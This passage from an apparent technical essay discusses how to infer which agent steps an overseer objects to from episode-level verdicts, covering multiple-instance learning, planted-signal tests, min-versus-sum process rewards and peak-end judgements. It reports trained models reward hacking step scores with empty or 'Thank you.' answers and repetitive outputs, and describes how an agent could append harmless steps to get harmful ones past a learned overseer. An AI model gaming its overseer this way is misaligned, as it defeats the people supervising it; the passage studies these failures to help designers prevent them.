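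That learner can't explain the other 70 episodes either. Under the any-positive rule, a kind of step that occurs in a passed episode can't be a witness, and every common kind of fault occurs in some passed episodes. The remaining candidates are rare kinds of step that happen to occur only in failed episodes, whether or not they are faulty.

Now suppose that the overseer fails an episode if any step is faulty, and the designer labels each step with its episode's verdict. About 651 episodes fail. They contain 6,513 steps, of which 1,000 are faulty, so 85% of the steps labeled "faulty" are sound.

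These inherited labels are less harmful than you might expect from the 85% figure. If a classifier outputs probabilities and can tell faulty steps from sound ones, it learns how often each kind comes from a failed episode.

| The overseer fails an episode with | Faulty steps from failed episodes | Sound steps from failed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| three faults or more | 22.5% | 5.3% |
| one fault or more | 100% | 61.3% |

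In both rows the classifier ranks faulty steps above sound ones. But at the usual 50% cut-off, it classifies every step as sound under the three-strikes rule and every step as faulty under the any-positive rule. Cut-offs of 10% for the three-strikes rule and 80% for the any-positive rule would classify every step correctly, but the designer can choose them only if she knows the overseer's rule and roughly how common faults are.

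### When inherited labels are good enough

Kozdoba, Moroshko and colleagues (2018), in *Multi Instance Learning For Unbalanced Data*, prove the general version of this for the any-positive rule. When there are B negative bags for every positive one and each positive bag contains few witnesses, a flexible classifier trained on inherited labels with enough data gives every witness a score of 1 and every negative instance a score of about 1/(B + 1), so any cut-off between the two scores separates them perfectly.

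The proof assumes that the negative instances in positive bags look like those in negative bags. Real data often break this assumption. In photographs, traffic lights are more common near cars, so a learner looking for cars sees many traffic lights with the label "car". If a kind of negative instance is r times as common in positive bags as in negative ones, its score becomes about

r / (r + B),

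which stays below 0.5 as long as r is smaller than B. For example, an agent might apologise after its mistakes, so that apologies are 12 times as common in failed episodes as in passed ones. With 30 passed episodes for every failed one, an apology scores 0.29 and the classifier correctly calls it sound. With five passed episodes for every failed one, it scores 0.71, and the classifier treats apologising as misconduct.

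A large surplus of passed episodes therefore helps, although machine-learning researchers usually consider this imbalance a problem. The surplus can't help if apologies occur only in failed episodes. If every failed episode has both a fault and an apology, and no passed episode has either, a learner can't determine from the verdicts alone which of the two the overseer objected to.

Kozdoba and colleagues tested the theory on artificial points with 20 negative bags for every positive one. A straight line separated the true classes, but a linear classifier trained on inherited labels reached an average precision (a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.21. A network with two hidden units reached 1. The linear classifier did poorly because the scores it has to learn aren't a simple function of the features, even when the true labels are.

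They also trained networks to predict caption words from photographs, each cut into 144 overlapping patches. Noisy-or pooling did slightly better than inherited labels, with a mean average precision of 0.30 against 0.26 over 1,000 words, and 0.59 against 0.56 over 63 words that name objects. The researchers used training settings that others had tuned for noisy-or, which may have widened the gap. They had no labels for the patches, so they could score only whole photographs.

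### The share of witnesses

Inherited labels become more accurate as the proportion of positive instances in positive bags rises. Carbonneau and colleagues call this proportion the witness rate. In the ten-step example, it is 15% when any fault fails an episode. They compared 16 methods on bags built to have a chosen witness rate. One data set used bags of 20 letters, with three letters as the positive kinds. The other used bags of 100 simulated particle collisions, with one positive kind. Each training set had 50 positive and 50 negative bags, and they made ten versions for every witness rate.

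All methods did worse at low witness rates. When more than half of the instances in positive bags were witnesses, ordinary classifiers trained with each instance given its bag's label found the positive instances as well as the best multiple-instance methods. For labelling whole bags at these high witness rates, methods that compare or summarise bags did better than methods that classify instances first, with mean AUC ranks of 5.7 and 11.3 (lower is better). At witness rates below 50%, the ranks were closer, at 7.7 and 9.3.

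The best method at the lowest witness rates depended on the data. On the letters, MI-SVM was clearly the best at labelling bags. It is a support vector machine that represents each positive bag by its single most positive instance, which is exactly right when each positive bag has one witness. But on the particle collisions, two methods that compare whole bags did better.

Raising the witness rate didn't always improve the classification of individual letters. Some methods are trained only to classify bags correctly, so once they find one of the three positive letters in a bag, training doesn't reward them for recognising the other two. An overseer trained this way could flag every failed episode by recognising leaks, and never learn that unapproved payments are also faults, if the failed episodes in its training data all contained leaks.

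In a separate comparison on 58 problems with photographs, bird songs and newsgroup posts, the two methods that labelled instances best both started by giving each instance its bag's label. One trained only on those labels, and the other relabelled the instances with its own predictions and retrained until the labels stopped changing. Both did well even though, on average, only 3.7% of the posts in a positive newsgroup bag were positive.

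These results may also explain why very different methods did well on the musk data. According to Carbonneau and colleagues, published estimates of the witness rate run from 82% to 100% for Musk 1 and from 23% to 90% for Musk 2. If nearly every conformation of a musk in Musk 1 counts as positive, it matters little whether a method averages, takes the maximum or ignores the bags. This fits the results of Dietterich and colleagues, whose box methods that ignored the bags came close to iterated discrimination on Musk 1 but fell far behind on Musk 2. Carbonneau and colleagues also suggest that the high witness rates estimated for a popular set of fox photographs could mean that classifiers recognise the forest and not the fox. Nobody can check this because the data have no instance labels.

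A related experiment changed the negative instances between training and testing. The researchers trained on bags that drew their negative letters from one half of the alphabet, then gradually replaced these letters in the test bags with letters from the other half. Most methods got worse, but for most of these, accuracy fell while the AUC for whole bags hardly changed. They still ranked the bags well, and only the cut-off had become wrong. A designer could meet the same problem when an agent starts a new kind of task and produces new kinds of correct steps.

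### A false signal planted in the training bags

In all these cases the learner had wrong or ambiguous labels for the instances. A model can also learn the wrong rule when another rule explains its training bags just as well. Raff and Holt tested for this by adapting unit tests from software engineering, which each check one property of a program. They generated artificial bags whose instances have 16 features each, and planted a false signal that a model can use only by breaking the assumed rule.

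The planted-item test works as follows.

1. Fill every bag with background instances, whose features vary around 0.
2. Add one to four witnesses to each positive bag. Witnesses have features that are either slightly higher on average or more spread out than those of the background.
3. In the training data, add one planted item to every negative bag. Its features are all close to −10, so it is much easier to recognise than a witness.
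4. In the test data, put the planted item in every positive bag and leave it out of the negative ones.

Under the any-positive rule, the planted item is a negative instance, so moving it from negative training bags to positive test bags shouldn't change any label. A model that has learned "positive if there is no planted item" will rank the test bags in reverse. Raff and Holt count a model as failing if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing.

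The two-kinds test also has a planted item, but a positive bag needs witnesses of two kinds, A and B. Each negative bag has one instance of either kind, and each positive bag has one to four of each. The changed-counts test has no planted item. Its negative training bags have one or two instances of either A or B, but its negative test bags have 35 to 40 of one kind. A model that learned to add up all instances of A and B will classify those test bags as positive.

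The researchers trained seven neural networks on 100,000 bags for each test. TransMIL uses self-attention between instances, GNN-MIL turns each bag into a graph, and the Hopfield model uses a form of associative memory. CausalMIL infers a label for each instance. The table gives the training AUC, then the test AUC.

| Model | Planted item | Two kinds | Changed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.998, 1.000 | 0.999, 0.000 | 0.744, 0.496 |
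| CausalMIL | 0.999, 1.000 | 0.745, 0.500 | 0.752, 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.807, 0.827 | 0.992, 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 1.000, 0.000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.999, 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.949, 0.000 | 0.998, 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.997, 0.678 | 0.995, 0.000 |
| Hopfield | 0.495, 0.488 | 0.540, 0.503 | 0.493, 0.515 |

Four popular networks separated the training bags of the planted-item test perfectly, then ranked every positive test bag below every negative one. Their training scores did not reveal this failure because the training bags contain only two combinations of facts.

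| Bag | Has a witness | Has the planted item |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, training | no | yes |
| Positive, training | yes | no |
| Negative, test | no | no |
| Positive, test | yes | yes |

Four rules fit the training bags: "has a witness", "has no planted item", "has a witness and no planted item", and "has a witness or no planted item". Raff and Holt argue that only the first two do. All four give the same label to every training bag, so no amount of such data can favour one of them. The networks had 100,000 bags and still learned to rely on the planted item, presumably because it was easier to detect. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on labelled bags are prone to such shortcuts, particularly when training data are scarce, but here more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

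Something similar could easily happen with an overseer's verdicts. Suppose every passed trip in the training data ends with the agent double-checking the bookings, and no failed trip does. A model may learn that a trip fails when the double-check is missing. An agent trained against this model would learn to add a double-check and could go on leaking passports. Spammers and malware authors have used this trick for years, adding harmless content to messages and files to get them past filters. A monotone model with failure as the positive label is immune because an extra step can't lower its failure score.

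### What the unit tests establish

Passing the planted-item test proves little about whether a method is sound. One of the older methods in the comparison ignores the any-positive rule and gives every instance its bag's label, yet it passed with an AUC of 0.998. Raff and Holt acknowledge that a test can show a method is faulty but can't show that it is sound.

Some of the failures are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper counts the Hopfield model among five popular networks that fail, but the model's training AUC on the planted-item test was 0.495, so it hadn't learned anything and didn't fail by the paper's own definition. mi-Net failed the changed-counts test with a test AUC of 0.496, which is indistinguishable from chance.

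mi-Net's result on the two-kinds test is stranger, because a network that takes the maximum of instance scores is monotone. In that test, a positive test bag contains an instance of A, an instance of B and the same sort of background as a negative bag, so it has everything that a negative bag has, and more. The AUC of such a network therefore can't be below 0.5 except by sampling error, and the reported value is 0.000. Raff and Holt blame overfitting, which could explain a high training AUC but not this. Either the network they tested did something more than take a maximum, or the figure is a mistake. A plain maximum can reach at most about 0.84 on these bags, because half of the negative bags contain whichever kind it scores higher. Two older support vector machines that classify a bag by its highest-scoring instance came close to that, at 0.818 and 0.828.

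The researchers present the two-kinds and changed-counts tests as tests of the threshold rule. But both tests require only one of each kind, so the true rule is what Weidmann and colleagues call presence-based. No test checks whether a model can learn a rule such as "at least two approvals". mi-Net and CausalMIL are designed for the any-positive rule, so nobody should expect them to learn a rule that requires two kinds. The paper says that a model needs to pass only the tests for properties it claims to have.

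The largest objection to the planted-item test is that a model can fail it by learning a legitimate rule. "Positive if the planted item is absent" is a count-based rule with a maximum of zero for one concept, and it is also a rule with a single repulsion point. Raff and Holt say that a model that fails the test is invalid as a multiple-instance model under all circumstances. That holds for cancer, which a missing cell can't cause, but not for an overseer who marks every trip without a request for approval as failed. The test measures whether a model has a particular restriction built in, and the designer has to decide whether that restriction suits the overseer.

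The same network can fail with one planted signal and succeed with another. Attention pooling ranked the bags in reverse on the planted-item test but perfectly on the two-kinds test, where the planted item was just as reliable in training. Because the outcome depends on the data as well as the design, a designer would learn more by planting a harmless step in her own passed episodes and moving it at test time.

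A follow-up paper, *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, 2025), attributes the failures to a shared design, in which an unrestricted layer follows the pooling. Raff and Holt are among its co-authors, so it isn't an independent check. It proposes a network that turns each instance into a long vector, adds up the vectors in a bag, and measures how strongly the sum matches each of several learned concept vectors. The best match decides the label. Because unrelated long vectors are nearly perpendicular, an unrelated instance changes the match by about zero on average.

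This guarantee is weaker than that of a maximum. Each unrelated instance adds a small random amount that may be negative, and the combined interference from n such instances typically grows with the square root of n. If the vectors behave like random ones, this interference becomes as large as the signal from one witness when the bag has about as many instances as the vectors have dimensions. Dhrubo and colleagues concede that noise remains a factor.

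### Crediting the weakest step or summing the scores

In reinforcement learning, a wrong rule also changes what the agent learns to do. Researchers who train language models to solve mathematical problems often use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They usually choose among finished solutions by comparing their lowest step scores, on the grounds that one wrong step ruins a calculation. But standard training with step scores adds them up. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this mismatch makes models exploit the scores, and they propose using the minimum in training too.

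Training makes a step more or less likely according to its return. Under the sum, a step's return is the total of the scores from that step onwards, usually with later scores discounted. Under the minimum, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get 0. The table shows the undiscounted returns for a solution with three good planning steps followed by a wrong calculation and a wrong answer.

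| Step | Score | Return, sum | Return, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 2, planning | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 3, planning | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 4, wrong calculation | −0.8 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| 5, wrong answer | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Before any comparison with other solutions, the sum rewards the first two steps of a failed solution and penalises the attempt to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues observed models that learned to plan without solving anything. The minimum also stays within the range of a single score, however long the solution is.

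To avoid rewriting the training program, they multiply each score by a weight before adding up as usual. The weights are

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T),

where rᵢ is the score of step i and T is a small number. Nearly all the weight then falls on the lowest score. This is a softmax-weighted mean with the sign reversed, because here a low score marks a bad step.

They trained the process reward model on PRM800K, a data set in which people judged individual steps, and then used it to train three small models from the Qwen family. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, below the 39.5% of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives each model's average benchmark score after training with the minimum, and compares step scores with a reward of 1 for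 a correct final answer. For the last column, they checked final answers for only a tenth of the problems.

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Step scores and some final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The minimum is clearly better than the sum here. The differences between the last three columns are less certain because the researchers report the best saved version of each model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined method leads final answers alone by five points, but 90% of that lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23. AMC23 has 40 problems, so the 22.5-point gain there amounts to nine problems.

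Using the minimum delayed when models began to exploit the step scores but didn't prevent it. In every run that used only step scores, the models eventually learned to give irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. In the run that Cheng and colleagues describe, this began at training step 270. They explain that the process reward model reads a solution from left to right and scores each step without any indication that nothing follows.

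The minimum adds to this incentive because extra steps can lower it but never raise it. If the agent in the example stops after planning, its minimum is 0.9, while a complete, correct solution whose weakest step scores 0.7 has a minimum of 0.7. The complete solution would have the higher sum. An empty answer contains no bad steps, so it passes a rule that checks only for them. Rewarding correct final answers on some problems fixes this by adding something the solution must contain, as a checklist does.

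Checking final answers can also fail. In one run, training collapsed within five steps after the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checking program still accepted as correct. The program followed a metadata rule because it checked only the result, and the model learned to exploit what the rule left out.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* applies the same idea one stage earlier, when the process reward model learns from final answers. The paper criticises two existing methods. One adds up or averages the step scores, so every step counts equally toward the result. The other restarts the solution many times from each step and scores the step by how often the restarts reach the right answer. That score partly measures how well the model recovers afterwards, so a wrong step can score high if the model usually corrects it.

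The paper's alternative pools step scores with a softmax-weighted mean, which at low temperatures comes close to the maximum error score. The paper proves that with enough data this identifies the faulty instances, provided that the temperature is low enough and no kind of sound instance is vastly more common in failed bags than in passed ones. The second condition is close to the one Kozdoba and colleagues found for inherited labels. In both cases, passed episodes must contain enough of each kind of sound step for the model to learn that it is harmless. If the temperature is very low, however, nearly all the training signal goes to one instance and other faults get too little.

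The proof also requires the any-positive rule to hold, and labeling solutions by their final answers doesn't guarantee that. A solution can contain a wrong step and still end with the right answer, for instance if two errors cancel out. The learner then treats every step as sound, the same mistake that caused 775 faulty steps to be counted as sound under the three-strikes rule.

Whether the minimum is right depends on the task. Suppose the passport scan in the trip example is sent correctly, so that the wrong date in step 4 is the worst step. Under the minimum, steps 1 to 4 are all penalized for the wrong date and later steps have a return of 0, so the agent gains nothing directly by fixing the date in step 5, as under the any-positive rule. The minimum is also wrong for an agent that tries several patches on a broken program until one works. If its patches score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the minimum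 is 0.1, which ranks it below an agent that submits one patch scoring 0.5 and gives up. The maximum, 0.9, ranks them correctly. Choosing between the minimum and the maximum is equivalent to choosing which side counts as positive, and here it determines whether the agent learns to keep trying.

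## Which rule an overseer's verdicts follow

A designer can match the learner's rule to the overseer's only if she knows how the overseer turns steps into a verdict. Overseers can't always tell her, because people often don't know how they reach an overall judgment. The most useful evidence comes from psychological studies of how people judge an experience after it ends, studies in which people rated both the parts and the whole of a conversation or web search, and records of AI systems with labels on both steps and outcomes.

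### Judging an episode after it ends

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, each student did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 students chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. Six of the other 11 students chose the shorter one.

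The researchers explain this with what psychologists call the peak-end rule. People judge an episode by its worst moment and its last moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. If dᵢ is the discomfort at moment i of n, the judgement is roughly

D = (max dᵢ + dₙ) / 2.

The rule also describes how people judge someone else's experience, which is closer to an overseer's task. In an earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues summarise, people read lists of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. The peak and end ratings, weighted equally, accounted for 94% of the variance in their judgements, and adding duration raised this by only three percentage points. In a study of colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes, doctors and nurses judged each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's own ratings. Their judgements also followed the worst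 and final moments and were unrelated to the procedure's length.

People in the first of these experiments judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the only difference was five extra minutes of discomfort. The sum rises from 15 to 19, so they weren't adding the ratings. The peak-end score falls from 8 to 6, but the plain mean also falls, from 5 to 4.75, so the comparison doesn't rule out the collective rule.

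The peak-end rule depends on order and isn't monotone. Suppose an overseer rates the badness of each step of the trip from 0 to 10, with 3 for the wrong date, 9 for the leaked passport scan and 0 for everything else. The trip scores (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5. If the agent had reported to the traveller first and emailed the scan last, the same ten steps would score 9. With a cut-off of 5, the trip passes in the original order and fails in the new one. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to follow harmful steps with harmless ones.

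*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes from studies of this kind. The peak-end score had an average correlation of 0.58 with people's overall judgements, while duration had practically no effect. The peak-end score predicted those judgements better than the beginning or the trend did, but the plain average of all the moments predicted them about as well. For a designer, this is the most important result in the literature, because people could be following either the peak-end rule or the average, which are quite different rules.

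Individual studies also disagree about which parts matter. *Mental effort and discomfort* describes a mentally demanding task in which the average, the peak and the end each explained part of people's later ratings that the others did not. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, 47 people did an exercise test that ended with two easier minutes. Their worst breathlessness explained 43% of the variance in what they recalled, and the final level added nothing. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of whole days in which the time-weighted average was the best predictor and people largely ignored the end. It also cites evidence that the influence of peak and end weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. An overseer who judges an episode the same afternoon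 may therefore follow a different rule from one who reviews a month's work from memory.

These findings concern pain, effort and mood, and an overseer of an agent can usually reread the record. Rereading should help, but it may not be enough, since most of the students in the cold-water experiment knew which trial had lasted longer and didn't use that knowledge when choosing.

### Ratings of the parts and the whole

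Jiang, Hassan Awadallah and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding and Predicting Graded Search Satisfaction*, used 476 sessions of at least two queries from Bing's search logs. Paid annotators rated the results of each query from 0 to 2 and the whole session from 1 to 5. The session rating had a correlation of 0.77 with the mean of the query ratings, but only 0.27 with their sum. Session ratings were slightly lower for sessions with more queries. This looks like the collective rule, though the same people gave both kinds of rating, which may have made the two more consistent.

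People can also be satisfied with a dialogue that contains a bad response. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had five workers rate each of 40 conversations about which film to watch. The workers first rated three of the recommender's responses and then, on a new page, the whole conversation, without being able to go back. The conversations they found satisfactory overall contained 96% of the relevant responses and 43% of the irrelevant ones. If one irrelevant response were enough to make a conversation unsatisfactory, the second figure would be zero. The pattern is closer to the any-positive rule with success as the positive label, since a relevant response nearly always went with a good overall rating. However, the sample is small, and only six of the 40 conversations were clearly unsatisfactory.

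Researchers disagree about which turns count most. Siro and colleagues found that a successful suggestion in the final turn weighed more than earlier ones, and *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports that satisfaction with a search session depends mostly on the last query. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) likewise cites work in which measures that favour recent queries matched users' satisfaction best. But in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), early turns mattered more. The researchers collected 1,131 dialogues in which people asked an agent questions, and tried to predict which of two dialogues the same user had rated higher. Averaging the user's own turn ratings predicted this correctly 86.6% of the time, and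 weighting early turns more heavily raised the figure to 87.8%.

The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. Someone who wants one good film stops once she gets a suggestion she likes, so the last suggestion matters most to her. Someone who asks several separate questions has no reason to care most about the last answer. If so, a designer can't apply weights from a study of films to an agent that moves money. The small gain from position weights also suggests that the plain mean is a reasonable starting point when the parts are fairly independent.

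### Right answers that contain wrong steps

When a program checks the final answer, the rule behind the verdict is known, but the verdict can still differ from the one the any-positive rule would give. *ProcessBench* (2024) collects mathematical solutions in which people looked for the first wrong step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share that contained a wrong step was 3.5% on the easiest of its four problem sets, 18.8% and 32.2% on the next two, and 51.8% on the hardest. If any wrong step made the outcome label a failure, all four figures would be zero.

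On the hardest problems, a learner that assumes the any-positive rule would treat every step as sound in 500 solutions marked correct, although 259 of them contain an error. On the easiest set, it would be wrong about seven of 200 solutions. The rule is a good approximation where models rarely make mistakes and a bad one near the limit of their ability. The solutions came from models of 2024 or earlier. Today's models may make fewer mistakes on the same problems, but people will also give them harder ones.

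*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes how researchers use such data to test a model that judges steps. The model must identify the first wrong step or label the whole solution correct, and its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. A model that reports an error in every solution scores zero, so the test is a good check for a learner that has learned too strict a rule.

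For agents, the rate depends heavily on what counts as a fault. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators go through coding runs that pass all their tests and mark redundant steps, which repeat something the agent has already done, and trial-and-error steps, which the agent later reverses, such as a wrong patch that it overwrites with the right one. *Annotrace* (2026), which describes software for labelling the steps of agent runs, likewise notes that successful runs may contain incorrect or redundant steps. Neither gives a rate, but in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which has 305 computer desktop tasks and an average of 55 steps per run, human annotators judged that 59.8% of the steps brought the agent closer to one of its subgoals. If all the remaining steps counted as faults, practically no episode of that length could pass under the any-positive rule. Many of them are probably harmless, such as opening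 a menu to see what it contains.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. Wang and colleagues used the language model Claude to annotate 96 runs from collections of failures, and found one that had reached the correct answer and gone wrong only in its procedure. Whoever labelled that run a failure was therefore not judging by the final answer alone. Wang and colleagues left it out of their statistics, so the figures given earlier cover 95 runs.

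People agree fairly well about agents' outcomes when the criteria are written down. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students marked every item of a rubric for failed runs of computer-use agents, and a second student repeated 30% of the work for three of the agents. Their kappa for whether a run had fully completed its task was between 0.77 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.94 for step labels on 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents, but both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably raised their agreement. For comparison, Siro and colleagues measured 0.41 for their workers' overall impressions of a conversation.

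### What makes an episode unsafe

Safety benchmarks also need a rule, because they have to label whole episodes as safe or unsafe. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) does this for agents that operate mobile phones. Its annotators review the whole episode before judging it, and if it is unsafe, they mark the exact step at which the risk first arose.

Annotators must name a step to blame in every unsafe episode, which is in effect close to the any-positive rule. This requirement fits a leaked passport scan well. It fits less well when harm builds up gradually, as when an agent makes ten small payments that together empty an account, or when the problem is something the agent failed to do, such as ask for approval.

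The label may also cover human work, because before judging, the annotators take control of the phone and finish the task wherever the agent stopped or failed, correcting its errors if necessary. A designer who uses the labels to judge an agent would want to know which part of an episode the annotators did.

### Fixing the rule in the instructions

The easiest way for a designer to know which rule an overseer follows is to give her the rule. *DistressBench* (2026) tests language models on conversations with people in crisis, and the researchers told the clinicians who graded the answers to grade only the final turn. Scoring by the final turn agreed with the clinicians at a kappa of 0.81. When the researchers instead credited a model for meeting a criterion at any turn, 13.5% more criteria counted as met and the agreement fell to 0.61. This shows that the clinicians largely followed the rule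 they had been given, though the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show the final turn is the right thing to grade.

Labeling every step would make the rule unnecessary, but this failed in the same study. The clinicians' labels for single turns had a kappa of about 0.03, or practically no agreement, while their labels for the final turn of the same conversations reached 0.64.

An overseer may give the last step extra weight without noticing, even if the designer told her to weigh all steps equally. So it is worth testing whether her verdicts follow the instruction, using the same test that would reveal a rule nobody wrote down.

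### Test episodes that separate the rules

One way to test which rule an overseer follows is to change one step in a real episode and compare the overseer's verdicts on the two versions. If the verdicts differ, the step matters, though a step that makes no difference in one episode may still matter in others. For example, under the three-strikes rule, repairing one of three faults turns a fail into a pass, but repairing one of two doesn't change the verdict. The most informative pairs therefore start from episodes near the pass mark. Swapping two steps tests whether order matters, and a single reliable change of verdict rules out every rule that treats an episode as an unordered bag of steps.

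In each pair, the rest of the record must still make sense after the change, so if the agent now sends the scan to the right address, no later step should mention a bounced email. The overseer should see the two versions at different times, mixed with other episodes. If she sees them side by side, she will judge the difference between them instead of each episode.

Next, the designer can vary the number of faults at a fixed episode length, and the length at a fixed number of faults. The table shows the verdicts four rules would give on three test episodes, using the same minor fault throughout.

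| Test episode | Any fault | Three faults | 30% of steps faulty | More than 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fault in 10 steps | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 faults in 10 steps | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 3 faults in 30 steps | fail | fail | pass | fail |

Each rule gives a different column of verdicts, so three episodes are enough to identify the rule if the overseer makes no mistakes and follows one of the four. Varying only one of the two quantities would leave some rules indistinguishable. For example, if every episode had ten steps, "three faults" and "30% of steps" would always give the same verdict.

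### Three thresholds that fit the same log

Ordinary logs often contain none of the episodes that would show which rule an overseer follows. Suppose a designer has 40 verdicts on ten-step episodes and wants to find the threshold t in the rule "fail if there are at least t faults". The 25 episodes that passed had no faults, and the 15 that failed had three, four or five each.

Thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 all fit the 40 verdicts. A threshold of 4 doesn't, because some episodes with three faults failed. Another thousand episodes like these wouldn't show which one is right, because the three thresholds give different verdicts only on episodes with one or two faults, and the log has none. Logs like this are plausible when faults cluster, because most episodes then have either several faults or none.

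| New ten-step episode | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fault | fail | pass | pass |
| 2 faults | fail | fail | pass |
| 3 faults | fail | fail | fail |

A good first test is an episode with two faults. If the overseer passes it, the threshold is 3. If she fails it, the threshold is 1 or 2, and her verdict on an episode with one fault shows which. The designer can make both test episodes by taking a failed episode with three faults and repairing one or two of the faults.

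Real overseers make mistakes, so one verdict isn't proof. Suppose she gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and the three thresholds are equally likely at the start. A pass on an episode with two faults has a probability of 0.9 if t = 3 and 0.1 otherwise, so the probability that t = 3 rises from one third to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 82%.

A pass on a second episode with two faults raises it to about 98%. The second episode should be different from the first, because she may remember her verdict if she sees the same one again.

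### Comparing rules on many verdicts

The same calculation works for any two rules. If the overseer errs with probability ε, a rule that predicts her verdict on an episode gives that verdict a probability of 1 − ε, and a rule that predicts the opposite gives it ε. Where both rules predict the same verdict, the factors cancel. Only the episodes on which the rules disagree count, and if a of these verdicts side with the first rule and b with the second, the evidence favours the first by a factor of

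((1 − ε) / ε)^(a − b).

With ε = 0.1, the factor is 9 for each verdict of difference. Two rules that disagree on 5 episodes out of 1,000 will both have high overall accuracy, and the designer can tell which is right only from those five. Constructing 20 episodes on which the rules disagree is far easier than waiting for 20 to turn up.

This comparison can favour one rule when both are wrong. Suppose that on 12 such episodes the verdicts split eight to four in favour of the first rule. The factor is 9⁴ = 6,561. But if the first rule were correct, the overseer would have made four mistakes in 12, and at an error rate of 10% she would make that many or more only 2.6% of the time. She is probably following a third rule, or a mixture of rules. Rules with adjustable cut-offs can also fit the overseer's mistakes, so the designer should set the cut-offs on some episodes and compare the rules on others.

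### A veto combined with an average

Many sensible overseers would fail any episode with a grave act and judge the rest by overall quality. If sᵢ is the severity of step i on a scale from 0 to 10, such a rule might be

fail ⇔ (some sᵢ ≥ 8) ∨ (mean of all sᵢ ≥ 1.5).

The trip fails because the leak has a severity of 9. If the scan had been sent correctly, only the wrong date would remain, the mean severity would be 0.3, and the trip would pass. The three test episodes in the table distinguish this rule from each of its two halves and from the any-positive rule.

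| Test episode | Veto only | Mean only | Veto or mean | Any fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leak (severity 9) in 10 steps | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Six minor faults (severity 3) in 10 steps | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Six minor faults (severity 3) in 30 steps | pass | pass | pass | fail |

A learner that assumes a single rule will misinterpret such an overseer's verdicts. If it uses the maximum, it must attribute the failure of the episode with six minor faults to one step, and may score a minor fault as badly as a leak. If it uses the mean, it may give leaks a very large weight to account for the episode that failed because of one leak, but a long enough episode still dilutes that weight.

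A better model gives each step two outputs, a probability gᵢ of being a grave act and a severity sᵢ for ordinary faults, and combines them as

P = max(g₁, …, gₙ, σ(a(m − θ))),

where m is the mean of the sᵢ, θ is the cut-off and a sets how sharp it is. To learn both parts, the model needs episodes that failed for each reason. Grave acts are rare in most logs, so the designer may have to construct some. She can also ask the overseer to tick a box beside each failing verdict to show whether it was for one serious act or for the work as a whole. That takes a second and removes most of the ambiguity.

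The psychological evidence suggests that people also mix rules without meaning to. A person whose ratings depend on the average, the peak and the end is taking a weighted sum of the three. A calm ending and good work elsewhere can then make up for one terrible moment, which a veto would not allow. To test whether an overseer applies a veto, a designer can take an episode with one grave act and improve everything else until no other fault remains. If the overseer ever passes it, she isn't applying a veto, whatever her instructions are.

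### Overseers who differ from one another

Suppose three overseers fail an episode if it has at least one, two and three faults respectively. Two of the three will fail an episode with exactly two faults. If a learner pools their verdicts without tracking who gave them, such episodes fail 67% of the time, as they would with a single erratic overseer. The designer can see that each overseer is consistent if she records who gave each verdict.

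The group's rule depends as much on how she combines the overseers' verdicts as on the overseers themselves. With these three, the group fails an episode at one fault if a single fail is enough, at two if the majority decides, and at three if a fail must be unanimous.

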